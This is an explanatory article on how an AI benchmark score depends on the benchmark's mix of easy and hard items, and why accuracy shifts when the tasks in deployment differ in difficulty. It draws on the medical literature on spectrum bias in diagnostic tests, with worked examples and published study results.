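# Why benchmark accuracy fails to transfer when deployment difficulty mix differs

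## What a benchmark score averages over

A benchmark is a standardised test for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, with a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for marking the answers. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items that the system gets right. Researchers use these scores to track progress, developers use them to advertise their systems, and buyers and regulators use them to judge how a system will behave in real use.

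Accuracy on a benchmark is an average, so it depends on which items the benchmark contains. A system scores higher on a set of mostly easy items than on a set with many hard ones. If the tasks in deployment are harder or easier than the benchmark items, the same system's accuracy changes. Medical researchers have studied this problem in diagnostic tests since 1978 and came to call it spectrum bias.

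### Benchmarks, items and deployment

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset represents a task or set of abilities. The metric counts successes and failures on individual outputs and summarises them over the whole dataset as a single number. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) widens the definition to include tests in which people interact with the system, and specifies that the test data must be separate from the training data.

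Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed 25 benchmarks in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, including the mathematics test AIME24, which has 30 items, the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond, which has 198, and the school science test ScienceQA, which has 4,241. An item may be a multiple-choice question, a problem with one numerical answer or a software fault that the system has to repair, but it normally carries the same weight as every other item in the benchmark. On a 30-item test, each item is worth 3.3 percentage points, whether nearly every model solves it or nearly every model fails. The score therefore depends heavily on how many of the items are hard.

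A benchmark's difficulty mix is its shares of easy, medium and hard items. Sun and colleagues treat this mix as part of what defines a benchmark, because two sets of questions on the same subject can lead to different conclusions about the same models if their difficulty mixes differ.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deployment as putting a system into operational use and making it available to users in real-world settings. Tasks in deployment also have a difficulty mix, though usually nobody has written it down. The target mix is the difficulty mix of the particular use someone wants to make a claim about, and field accuracy is the share of tasks the system gets right in that use.

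### Why people read the score as a property of the system

Part of the reason is that benchmarks are designed to compare systems. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and found that benchmarking rests on the idea that if the test conditions stay constant, any difference between two systems' responses must come from the systems. This is reasonable for comparison, since two models that answer the same 500 questions under the same rules have faced the same difficulty, and (chance aside) the questions cannot account for a gap between their scores. But it gives no reason to expect either score to hold on another set of questions. Burden and colleagues list this dependence on one particular distribution of test items among the method's limitations.

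Evaluators cannot test a system on every input it will meet, so they test it on a sample and generalise. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of ImageNet, an influential collection of labelled images. Few applications need exactly ImageNet's categories, but researchers cared about the scores because they took a strong result as evidence that a model could handle varied images in general. The paper argues that this inference works only if the benchmark captures enough of the relevant structure of the deployment setting to predict performance there. Task difficulty is part of that structure, and a benchmark can closely match a deployment setting in subject and format but differ greatly from it in difficulty.

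A model's accuracy depends on which test items were chosen, but "the model is 86% accurate" makes it sound like a fixed property, such as a car's weight. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) criticises benchmarks whose makers treat scores as self-explanatory and never specify what real-world quality the scores should measure. Organisations then base deployment decisions on figures that look rigorous but may be of little use for predicting where a particular deployment will fail.

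Some researchers reserve the word "capability" for a property of the system itself. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability as an underlying property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and an accuracy score as tied to one benchmark's mix of items. To predict performance on a new task, an evaluator needs to know both the system's capability and the task's demands.

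*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which they mean. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark. If an office's tasks are harder on the whole than the benchmark's questions, they come from a different population, and neither figure measures accuracy on them.

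### One model, two difficulty mixes

In an imaginary example, every task is either easy or hard, and a system called Model A gets 98% of easy tasks and 40% of hard tasks right. The benchmark's tasks are 80% easy and 20% hard. A company then deploys Model A for work in which 40% of tasks are easy and 60% are hard. The table gives the results per 1,000 tasks.

| | Easy tasks | Right | Hard tasks | Right | All right | Accuracy |
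|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 800 | 784 | 200 | 80 | 864 | 86.4% |
| Company's use | 400 | 392 | 600 | 240 | 632 | 63.2% |

Accuracy falls by 23.2 percentage points because the company gives the model a larger share of hard tasks. The model still solves 98% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones.

The change looks worse when counted in errors. Model A makes 136 mistakes per 1,000 items on the benchmark and 368 per 1,000 tasks in use, about 2.7 times as many. A manager who hired enough staff to catch and correct 136 mistakes, based on the benchmark score, would have far too few people. The benchmark results contained a warning, since 120 of the 136 mistakes came from the hard items, but the single percentage did not show this.

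How far the score can move depends on the distance between the model's two accuracies. For Model A that distance is 58 points, so every 10% of the workload that shifts from easy to hard costs 5.8 points. With only easy tasks it would score 98%, with only hard tasks 40%, and some mix of the two produces any figure in between. A model that did equally well on both grades would keep its score whatever the mix. (The general formula extends the same calculation to any number of difficulty levels.)

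Real benchmark averages also hide such differences. NIST compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. "Penguins in a Table" contains word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" tests whether models can tell if logical statements are valid. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each task, but on the table problems their performance varied more between questions and less between repeated attempts at the same question. When performance varies more between questions, changing the selection of questions can change the average more.

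The example simplifies in two ways. Real difficulty is a matter of degree, and it is not easy to establish that "hard" means the same thing on the benchmark as in the company's work. The example also assumes that Model A does exactly as well on hard tasks at work as on hard benchmark items. When that assumption fails, benchmark and workplace accuracy will differ even after a perfect adjustment for the difficulty mix.

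### When the benchmark understates field accuracy

A benchmark can also underestimate a model's accuracy in deployment. Suppose a second benchmark contains 20% easy items and 80% hard ones, and Model A scores 51.6% on it. If a firm's everyday work consists of 90% easy tasks and 10% hard ones, the same model will get 92.2% of it right. A firm that relied on the benchmark score could therefore reject a model that would handle most of its work correctly.

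Test designers have good reason to favor hard items. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that items far below the level of the best systems no longer distinguish one system from another, and that designers do not sample at random from the full range of difficulty. A test with mostly hard items is useful for ranking the strongest models but is a poor guide to how often any of them will fail on a routine request.

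OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document released with a family of models, reports error rates on conversations that the company built around cases its existing models handled poorly. It cautions that these rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

### Other causes of a gap between test and use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "evaluation gap" for the general failure of existing tests to reflect real-world performance. A mismatch in difficulty mix is one of several causes, and the others can create a gap even when the mix matches perfectly.

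If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data (data contamination), a high score may reflect memorised answers. Chance also affects the score because, as NIST explains, the questions are a sample from many similar ones and a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. Answer keys also contain mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge, in which 16 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. The work a model does in deployment may also differ in kind from the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent whose code functioned but still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

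These causes can affect a score in opposite directions. Contamination inflates it, while a wrong answer key can lower it by marking a correct answer as a failure. Working out how much each cause, including the difficulty mix, contributed to a gap between benchmark score and field accuracy therefore takes more data than the gap itself.

### Four measures from medicine

Medical testing has the longest record of evidence on how measured accuracy changes when the cases change. Medical researchers seldom report a single accuracy figure. They separate people with a condition from people without it and use four measures.

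Prevalence is the share of the tested group that has the condition. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example that shows all four. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs, sore throats and similar symptoms. About 10% of these patients have one, and the test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. For 1,000 patients, these figures give the following counts.

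| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Test negative | 28 | 828 | 856 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 100 out of 1,000. Sensitivity comes from the column of infected patients, 72 out of 100, and specificity from the column of uninfected patients, 828 out of 900, or 92%. Positive predictive value comes from the top row, where 72 of the 144 positive results are correct, or 50%. Half the positive results are wrong despite the 92% specificity because uninfected patients outnumber infected ones by nine to one, so an 8% error rate among them produces as many false positives as there are true positives.

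Now suppose the doctor uses the test in a group where half the patients are infected, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Of 500 infected patients, the test flags 360, and of 500 uninfected patients, it wrongly flags 40. Positive predictive value rises from 50% to 90%, but the share of all patients classified correctly falls from 90% to 82%, because the test does worse on infected patients and the group now contains more of them. The arithmetic is the same as for Model A, with infected patients in place of hard tasks and uninfected patients in place of easy ones.

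Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that a diagnostic test's sensitivity and specificity are rarely fixed. Both can change with the patients, because people close to the borderline between health and disease are harder to classify than people far from it. Doctors have long known that positive predictive value varies with prevalence, and many correct for this by using their own clinic's prevalence in the calculation, but that correction assumes sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

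## Spectrum bias in medical tests

In a 1978 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein reviewed the studies that had introduced diagnostic tests that were welcomed enthusiastically but later proved worthless. They found that researchers had often tried the tests on too narrow a range of patients and had often let the test result and the final diagnosis influence each other. Either fault can make sensitivity and specificity look higher than they are in ordinary practice. Testing on a narrow range of patients is the medical counterpart of scoring an AI system on a benchmark whose difficulty mix differs from that of its intended use.

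### Two tests that looked excellent

Ransohoff and Feinstein's main examples were a blood test for cancer and a blood test for bacterial infection. The cancer test measures carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance produced by tumours of the digestive tract and also found in the fetal gut. In the first report, Phil Gold and colleagues found CEA in the blood of 35 of 36 patients with colon or rectal cancer. They did not find it in healthy people or in patients with diseases of other organs, and it disappeared when surgeons removed the whole tumour.

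LeBel, Deodhar and Brown (1972), in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*, tried to repeat this result at the Cleveland Clinic with materials that Gold supplied. In their first series, the test detected only 65% of colorectal cancers. They then improved the method and tested 154 more cases. The test now detected 46 of 56 colorectal cancers (82%), but it was also positive in most patients with inflamed bowels and no sign of cancer.

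Specificity depended heavily on the comparison group. Of 14 healthy people in the second series, 12 tested negative, a specificity of 86%. Of 38 patients with colitis, ileitis or diverticulitis (inflammatory diseases of the bowel), 10 tested negative, a specificity of 26%. These groups are small, but a doctor who suspects bowel cancer usually has a patient with bowel symptoms, so 26% is closer to the figure the doctor needs.

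Severity also mattered among the patients without cancer. Moore and colleagues had tested 41 patients with colitis and found only one positive result, in a patient who turned out to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues noted that most of Moore's patients were outpatients, while their own were extremely ill and needed surgery. They also suspected that the test was detecting substances chemically related to CEA, which would help explain the false positives in several other diseases.

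Later research found the CEA test much less accurate than the first report did. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* pooled the published results and found a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 86% for colorectal cancer. *Evaluation of serum CEA, CYFRA21-1 and CA125 for the early detection of colorectal cancer* examined blood samples that people had given before their cancer was diagnosed, when it is harder to detect. At the usual cut-off, the test flagged 25% of those diagnosed within a year of giving blood and 14% of those diagnosed between one and two years after giving it.

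The nitro-blue tetrazolium test for infection uses a dye that turns dark blue in active white blood cells. Doctors hoped it would distinguish bacterial infections from other causes of fever. It too proved less useful than it first seemed when doctors tried it on a wider range of patients, some of whom tested positive without a bacterial infection or negative despite having one.

### One dipstick, two groups of patients

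The CEA studies came from different hospitals and used different versions of the test, so they cannot isolate the effect of the patients. In *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992), Lachs and colleagues compared groups of patients within one study of the urine dipstick, a chemical strip that doctors use to check quickly for urinary tract infection.

The study included 366 consecutive adults at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic whose doctors had ordered a urine test for suspected infection. Before the dipstick test, each doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of an infection. Laboratory staff who did not know these estimates then performed the dipstick test and cultured the urine. The culture served as the reference standard for infection.

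The dipstick had a sensitivity of 0.92 among the 107 patients whose doctors had put the probability above 50%, a group with many of the characteristic symptoms. Among the other 259 patients, whose doctors had put it at 50% or less, sensitivity was 0.56. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because the 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) do not overlap. The interval ran from 0.82 to 0.98 in the high-probability group, and its upper limit was 0.79 in the low-probability group.

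The strip therefore missed 8 of every 100 infected patients with an obvious clinical picture and 44 of every 100 without one. The rates differed because the two groups contained different kinds of infected patients. A difference in prevalence alone could not produce this gap, because sensitivity counts only infected people. Adding a thousand uninfected patients to either group would leave its sensitivity unchanged.

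A study that mixes the two kinds of patient will report a sensitivity between 56% and 92%, depending on its recruits. Overall sensitivity is 85% if 80% of the infected patients come from the high-probability group, but 67% if only 30% do. Willis (2008) points out in *Spectrum bias* that general practitioners need to know how a test performs in patients like the one they are examining, but studies tend to report weighted averages over broad populations.

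### Why errors cluster near the cut-off

Medical training still tends to present sensitivity and specificity as constants. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a 2021 primer, describes them as "inherently stable" and leaves the exceptions aside as an advanced topic. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain why the exceptions are common, using an approach that Hermann Brenner and Olaf Gefeller published in 1997.

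Many diseases are matters of degree. Fasting blood glucose, for example, varies continuously, and doctors diagnose diabetes when it reaches 7.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). A measurement may be slightly higher or lower than the person's true value, and the result is wrong when the two fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. A small error can therefore misclassify someone whose true value is 7.2 mmol/L, but not someone whose true value is 12.

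Suppose measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L, so about two-thirds of measurements land within 0.5 mmol/L of the true value. The chance of a wrong result then depends on how far the true value is from the cut-off, as follows.

| True glucose (mmol/L) | True status | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | No diabetes | 2% |
| 6.8 | No diabetes | 34% |
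| 7.2 | Diabetes | 34% |
| 8.0 | Diabetes | 2% |
| 9.0 | Diabetes | Below 0.01% |

Two hypothetical clinics each use this measurement on 100 diabetic patients. In the first, 80 patients have a true value of 7.2 and 20 have a true value of 8.0, and the test detects about 72 of the 100. In the second, 20 patients have a true value of 7.2 and 80 have a true value of 8.0, and the test detects about 91. A patient with a given true value has the same chance of a correct result in both clinics.

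In general, let c be the cut-off and p(x) the chance of a positive result for a person whose true value is x. Sensitivity is the average of p(x) over all people with x at or above c, and specificity is the average of 1 − p(x) over all people with x below c. The measuring method determines p(x), but both averages also depend on how many people have each value of x.

Other kinds of error work similarly. Two radiologists may disagree about a faint shadow on a scan while agreeing about a large one. A blood marker may rise in several diseases, so the target disease is hardest to rule out in people with a condition that resembles it. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of B-type natriuretic peptide, a marker for heart failure that kidney failure can also raise.

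### Same prevalence, different accuracy

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this process to see how much sensitivity and specificity could change. They kept the cut-off fixed and varied only the spread of true values in the population.

In one simulation, the true values formed a single bell curve, which the researchers shifted up or down. Lowering the curve made the disease rarer and left most of the remaining cases just above the cut-off, where the test often misses them. It also moved healthy people further below the cut-off, making them easier for the test to clear. Sensitivity therefore fell and specificity rose. Each varied by about 30 percentage points across the range they tried.

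In another simulation, the population had two humps, one well below the cut-off and one well above it. Few people were near the cut-off, so the test made few mistakes. The researchers reported sensitivity and specificity for both simulations at a prevalence of 20%, and the other columns follow from those two figures.

| Spread of true values | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases per 1,000 people | False positives per 1,000 people | Positive predictive value |
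|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve | 85% | 95% | 30 | 40 | 81% |
| Two separate humps | 98% | 99% | 4 | 8 | 96% |

The test makes almost six times as many mistakes in the first population as in the second, although 20% of each is ill. Prevalence alone can't distinguish the two populations because it measures how many people are on each side of the cut-off, not how far they are from it.

Two-humped populations are common in research because researchers often use case-control studies, in which they recruit one group of people who have the disease and a separate group who do not. If the cases come from a hospital ward and the controls from the general public, the study includes few people in between. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a pregnancy test. It would look better at an antenatal clinic, where the women are either clearly pregnant or friends and relatives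 who very probably are not, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

CEA levels show the same pattern in real patients. *A novel multiplex-protein array for serum diagnostics of colon cancer* reports a median of 8 nanograms per millilitre in 80 patients with early-stage colon cancer and 48 in 84 patients with late-stage cancer. The usual cut-off is 5, only slightly below the early-stage median, so many early-stage patients must fall below it. A study that recruits mainly advanced cases will therefore find a high sensitivity that does not apply to the early cases doctors most want to catch.

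A comparison between Portugal and Mozambique separates severity from prevalence unusually well. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) studied people with indigestion who were tested for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium. Pathologists looked for the bacterium in tissue samples under a microscope, and the researchers used a genetic test as the reference. The genetic test found infection in 98% of the 106 Portuguese participants and 93% of the 102 Mozambican participants, so prevalence was nearly equal.

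The same experienced pathologists read the samples from both countries, but with the microscope they found 100 of 104 infections in Portugal and only 63 of 95 in Mozambique, a sensitivity of 96% against 66%. Lunet and colleagues attribute the gap to lighter infections in Mozambique, which leave fewer bacteria to see. Of the infections the pathologists detected, 21% were mild in Mozambique, compared with 5% in Portugal. The laboratories prepared samples for the genetic test differently in the two countries, but the researchers argue that if this made the test miss infections in Mozambique, the microscope's true sensitivity there would be even lower. Earlier treatment against the bacterium doesn't explain the gap either, since sensitivity in Mozambique was still 66% among people who reported no such treatment.

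### What a wrong figure does to a diagnosis

The family doctor in the earlier example finds two published studies of the infection test. One tested the general population and gave the figures already used, a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. The other compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from its orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% for both measures.

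The doctor sensibly uses the 10% prevalence among the practice's patients rather than the share of infected people in either study. With the hospital figures, 1,000 patients would yield 97 true positives and 27 false positives, so a patient who tested positive would have a 78% chance of being infected. With the general-population figures, the chance would be 50%.

A doctor who trusted the hospital study would expect about one in five patients who test positive to receive antibiotics without having a bacterial infection, but the true figure is one in two. The doctor would also expect to miss 3 infections per 1,000 patients but would miss 28. Adjusting for prevalence did not prevent these errors, because the sensitivity and specificity in the formula came from patients who were unusually easy to classify.

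### The referral filter

Most patients see a specialist only after another doctor refers them. Because of this selection, known as the referral filter, the patients who have the disease tend to be further along, with clearer signs, so a test should detect a larger share of them. Patients without the disease were referred because something about them looked suspicious, so a test should wrongly flag a larger share of them too. Tests are therefore usually expected to have higher sensitivity and lower specificity among referred patients than among patients in general practice.

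Results from cervical smears closely match this expectation. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) analysed data from 1,781 women in France. Each woman had a smear and a direct examination of the cervix, with a tissue sample if anything looked abnormal. Of these women, 1,320 had come for routine screening and 461 had come to a referral clinic because an earlier smear was abnormal. Pathologists read every smear in the normal way. Two pathologists then reread each one without knowing the woman's history, and an independent expert settled any remaining disagreement.

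| Setting | Share with disease | Sensitivity, normal reading | Specificity, normal reading | Sensitivity, blind reading | Specificity, blind reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 5% | 70% | 94% | 75% | 92% |
| Referral clinic | 62% | 93% | 60% | 89% | 77% |

In the normal reading, specificity was 34 percentage points lower at the referral clinic. In the blind reading, the difference shrank to 15 points, and the difference in sensitivity shrank from 23 points to 14. Pathologists who knew that a woman had already had an abnormal smear were apparently more willing to call the new one abnormal. The blind reading also included a second opinion, which may account for some of the change. Still, the comparison suggests that the setting affected the readers as well as the mix of patients, and that correcting for the mix alone would have left part of the gap unexplained.

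### "Bias" or "effect"

Researchers disagree about what to call this variation. Ransohoff and Feinstein wrote about the spectrum of patients and about bias, and later authors combined the terms into "spectrum bias". In 2002, Sally Mulherin and William Miller argued for "spectrum effect", and Usher-Smith and colleagues agree. In their view, a test's performance inherently varies between groups of patients, whereas "bias" suggests a flawed study. The Portuguese and Mozambican results support this view, since sensitivity differed by 30 points without any obvious flaw in the design.

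Elie and Coste, building on earlier work by Goehring and colleagues, keep both terms but give them different meanings. Their distinction depends on the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a test result should change a doctor's estimate of the odds of disease. For a positive result, the ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. If a test flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, the ratio is 8, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by eight. For a negative result, the ratio is the share of sick people who test negative divided by the share of healthy people who do.

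In their scheme, a spectrum effect is any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups. It becomes a spectrum bias when the likelihood ratios also differ, because a doctor who uses the overall figures will then give some patients the wrong probability of disease. For example, in the normal reading, a positive cervical smear multiplied the odds of disease by 12.3 among women who came for screening and by 2.3 at the referral clinic.

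This scheme has practical appeal because it directs attention to differences that could change a decision. But it is less clear-cut than it looks, because the two likelihood ratios together determine both sensitivity and specificity, so if either truly changes, at least one ratio must change too. In practice, the scheme separates differences that a statistical analysis can detect in the ratios from those it cannot. When Elie and Coste accounted for several factors at once, a woman's age counted as a cause of spectrum bias only in the blind reading, and the clinic setting only in the normal one.

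A simpler convention is to call the change in a test's accuracy from one group to another the "spectrum effect", which is not an error, and to keep "spectrum bias" for the mistake of applying one group's accuracy to another. Even in a well-run hospital study, the accuracy figures depend on the mix of patients tested, so a family doctor who uses them unchanged is introducing spectrum bias.

### How much study design inflates accuracy

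Single examples show that the effect can be large, but not how large it usually is. To estimate its typical size, *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) compared well-designed and poorly designed studies of the same tests. It included 184 original studies, which contained 218 evaluations of tests.

To compare such different tests, they used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number. It is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. A useless test has a ratio of 1. If a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4, among people with the disease and 20 to 80, or 0.25, among people without it, so the ratio is 16.

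The relative diagnostic odds ratio compares studies with a particular design flaw to studies without it. A value of 1 means the flaw makes no difference, and a value above 1 means flawed studies report better results. Lijmer and colleagues found a value of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) for studies that recruited sick people and a separate control group, the largest effect of any flaw they examined.

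A threefold difference in the diagnostic odds ratio corresponds to a smaller change in sensitivity and specificity. For the test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, tripling the ratio from 16 to 48 raises each measure to about 87% if both rise equally. The number of errors still falls by more than a third.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of earlier studies), none of which Lijmer's team had used. They split case-control studies into two kinds and also examined other ways of choosing patients. Each row below compares one way of choosing patients with a standard alternative.

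| How the study chose patients | Number of studies | Relative diagnostic odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 5 | 4.9 | 0.6 to 37.3 |
| Other case-control designs | 37 | 1.1 | 0.4 to 3.4 |
| Patients already referred for the test | 36 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Excluded patients likely to cause errors | 85 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Favoured patients likely to cause errors | 43 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.7 |

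The figure of 4.9 fits the cut-off mechanism, because severe cases and healthy controls are the people furthest from the cut-off. But it comes from only five studies of two tests, and its interval is wide enough to be consistent with no effect. For the 80% test, 4.9 would mean an apparent sensitivity and specificity of about 90%, while the ends of the interval would mean 76% and 96%. The inflation was severe in studies of a blood test for certain bacterial infections but much smaller in studies of a questionnaire about alcohol problems.

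The bottom two rows of the table do not fit a simple effect of difficulty, because studies that left out patients likely to produce errors did not report better accuracy. Poor reporting may be partly responsible, since the original studies did not publish enough for Rutjes and colleagues to examine the clinical spectrum properly.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the relative diagnostic odds ratio may stay close to 1 when a flaw pushes sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. For example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 21, and so does a test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so the relative ratio between them is 1. The referral filter should shift sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions, so a summary based on the relative ratio can miss much of its effect.

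Some tests show hardly any inflation in measured accuracy from separate control groups. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reports that the overall results barely changed when reviewers dropped four studies that had recruited controls not suspected of having the disease. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. However, the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so those five studies could not have ruled out a sizeable effect.

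### Accuracy and prevalence across many tests

Researchers have also tested whether accuracy varies with prevalence when case-control studies are excluded. A 2013 reanalysis of 23 meta-analyses, which Usher-Smith and colleagues discuss, found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about one in three. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point that prevalence rose. Sensitivity showed no consistent trend. Within a single meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity differed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence.

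A far larger analysis from 2023, covering 6,909 studies from more than 550 meta-analyses, found that sensitivity tended to rise with prevalence and specificity tended to fall. The researchers sorted the studies in each meta-analysis into quarters by prevalence. The odds that a test would detect a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest quarter as in the lowest, and the odds that it would clear a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in low-prevalence studies would therefore have a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 81% in high-prevalence ones.

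These are associations, and prevalence is probably a proxy for the mix of patients. Where a disease is common, the cases are often more severe, and people without the disease often have similar symptoms. If prevalence rises without such changes, for example because a study recruits more of the same kind of case, there is no reason to expect sensitivity and specificity to change.

### Thirteen tests in two settings

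The averages would be useful for correcting individual tests if most tests moved in the same direction. In *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) checked whether they do by comparing patients before and after referral. They found nine systematic reviews with enough studies in both settings, covering 156 studies of 13 tests. The tests were seven signs or symptoms, four biomarkers, one questionnaire and one ultrasound scan.

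According to the standard account of the referral filter, a test should have lower sensitivity and higher specificity among non-referred patients than among referred ones. None of the 13 tests fit this pattern. Among non-referred patients, seven had higher sensitivity and lower specificity, two had higher values for both measures, and four had lower values for both. The table gives some of the differences in percentage points, with a plus sign where the figure was higher among non-referred patients.

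| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid test for influenza A | +21 | −1 |
| Mini-mental state examination for dementia | +10 | −7 |
| Stool test for bowel disease, lower cut-off | −7 | −19 |
| Ultrasound for sinusitis | −22 | −7 |

Vijfschagt and colleagues suggest several explanations. General practitioners may call a sign positive more readily when missing a disease would be dangerous, as with melanoma or bowel cancer, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity before referral. For ultrasound, milder disease and less experienced examiners may both reduce sensitivity in general practice. Some infections, such as influenza and streptococcal sore throat, were more common among non-referred patients because general practitioners treat nearly all cases themselves. The original studies contained too little detail to show how much each factor contributed.

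The results cover only thirteen tests, and some of the comparisons rest on three or four studies in a setting. For six of the seven signs and symptoms, the confidence intervals for the two settings overlapped. No study tested the same patients before and after referral, which would have been the most direct comparison. The results therefore do not establish that the usual pattern is reversed, and the pattern clearly holds in the French smear data. But the results do show that a doctor cannot assume the pattern holds for a test that nobody has checked.

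The findings are also compatible with the trend across 6,909 studies, because an average over hundreds of tests can have a clear direction while many individual tests go the other way. Setting is also different from prevalence, and Vijfschagt and colleagues note that most earlier research on prevalence took place in hospitals, among patients who had already been referred.

### Why a fixed correction fails

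The family doctor's two studies show that reducing published accuracy figures by a standard amount can still leave them too high. The hospital study, with 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity, has a diagnostic odds ratio of about 1,045. Dividing that by Lijmer's average of 3.0 lowers sensitivity and specificity to about 95% each, and the chance that a positive result is correct falls from 78% to 67%. For this doctor's patients, the correct figure is 50%. To reach it, the doctor would have had to divide the odds ratio by 35 and also know that sensitivity should fall much further than specificity.

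A correction based on prevalence would miss the difference between the two simulated populations, since 20% of each is ill, and would predict almost the same sensitivity in Portugal and Mozambique. A correction based on setting could make the estimate worse. According to evidence from Vijfschagt's team, raising the sensitivity estimate for the rapid influenza test because the patients had been referred would move it in the wrong direction.

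The same objection applies to subtracting a fixed number of points from AI benchmark scores. The imaginary Model A's accuracy fell 23 percentage points when a company with harder tasks deployed it, but rose 41 points between a hard benchmark and a firm with mostly easy work. Subtracting 10 points would be too small a correction for the first company and a correction in the wrong direction for the second.

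The dipstick study provides a better starting point because it reports sensitivity separately for patients with a high and a low prior probability of infection. A clinic that knows roughly how its infected patients divide between those groups can estimate its own overall sensitivity. The estimate assumes that sensitivity within each group is the same at the clinic as in the study. The French pathologists judged smears differently when they knew the patient's history, which is a reason to check that assumption with a sample of local cases.

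## Accuracy as a weighted average over difficulty

A system's overall accuracy on an AI benchmark is a weighted average, like a dipstick's overall sensitivity in a clinic, but taken over groups of items instead of groups of patients. Each group, called a stratum, contains items of similar difficulty. The system's accuracy curve is its accuracy on each stratum, from easiest to hardest.

### From patients to items

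In the French smear study, 70 of the women with disease came from the screening group and 285 from the referral clinic. The normal reading's pooled sensitivity, based on Elie and Coste's figures, is therefore about 88%, close to the referral clinic's 93%. With equal numbers of women with disease from each setting, it would have been 81.5%.

Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017), in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, argue that a test's sensitivity is undefined unless one specifies the group of people. About 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis have an antibody called rheumatoid factor. Even a perfect test for the antibody would detect a smaller share of arthritis cases in a group where fewer people with arthritis had it. Similarly, "the accuracy of Model A" is incomplete unless one specifies the set of tasks.

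The main terms correspond as follows.

| Medical testing | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patient | Item or task |
| Closeness to the diagnostic cut-off | Difficulty |
| Sensitivity in a group of similar patients | Accuracy in a stratum |
| Mix of patients in the study | Difficulty mix of the benchmark |
| Mix of patients in the clinic | Target mix |
| Reference standard | Answer key |

Difficulty falls as severity rises, so a severe case corresponds to an easy item and a mild case just above the cut-off corresponds to a hard one.

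### Where the comparison breaks down

A medical test can miss a disease or flag a healthy person, so it needs both sensitivity and specificity. Most benchmarks have no equivalent of the healthy person, so a single accuracy curve is enough. On a mathematics problem, for example, a system either gives the right answer or doesn't. *RELIC* (2025) is an exception. It tests whether language models can tell if a string of symbols could come from a given grammar, and only some of its strings could. Accuracy on the two kinds of string differs between models, partly because some models are biased towards one answer. A benchmark like this needs two accuracy curves, and its overall score depends on the share of positive cases as well as on difficulty.

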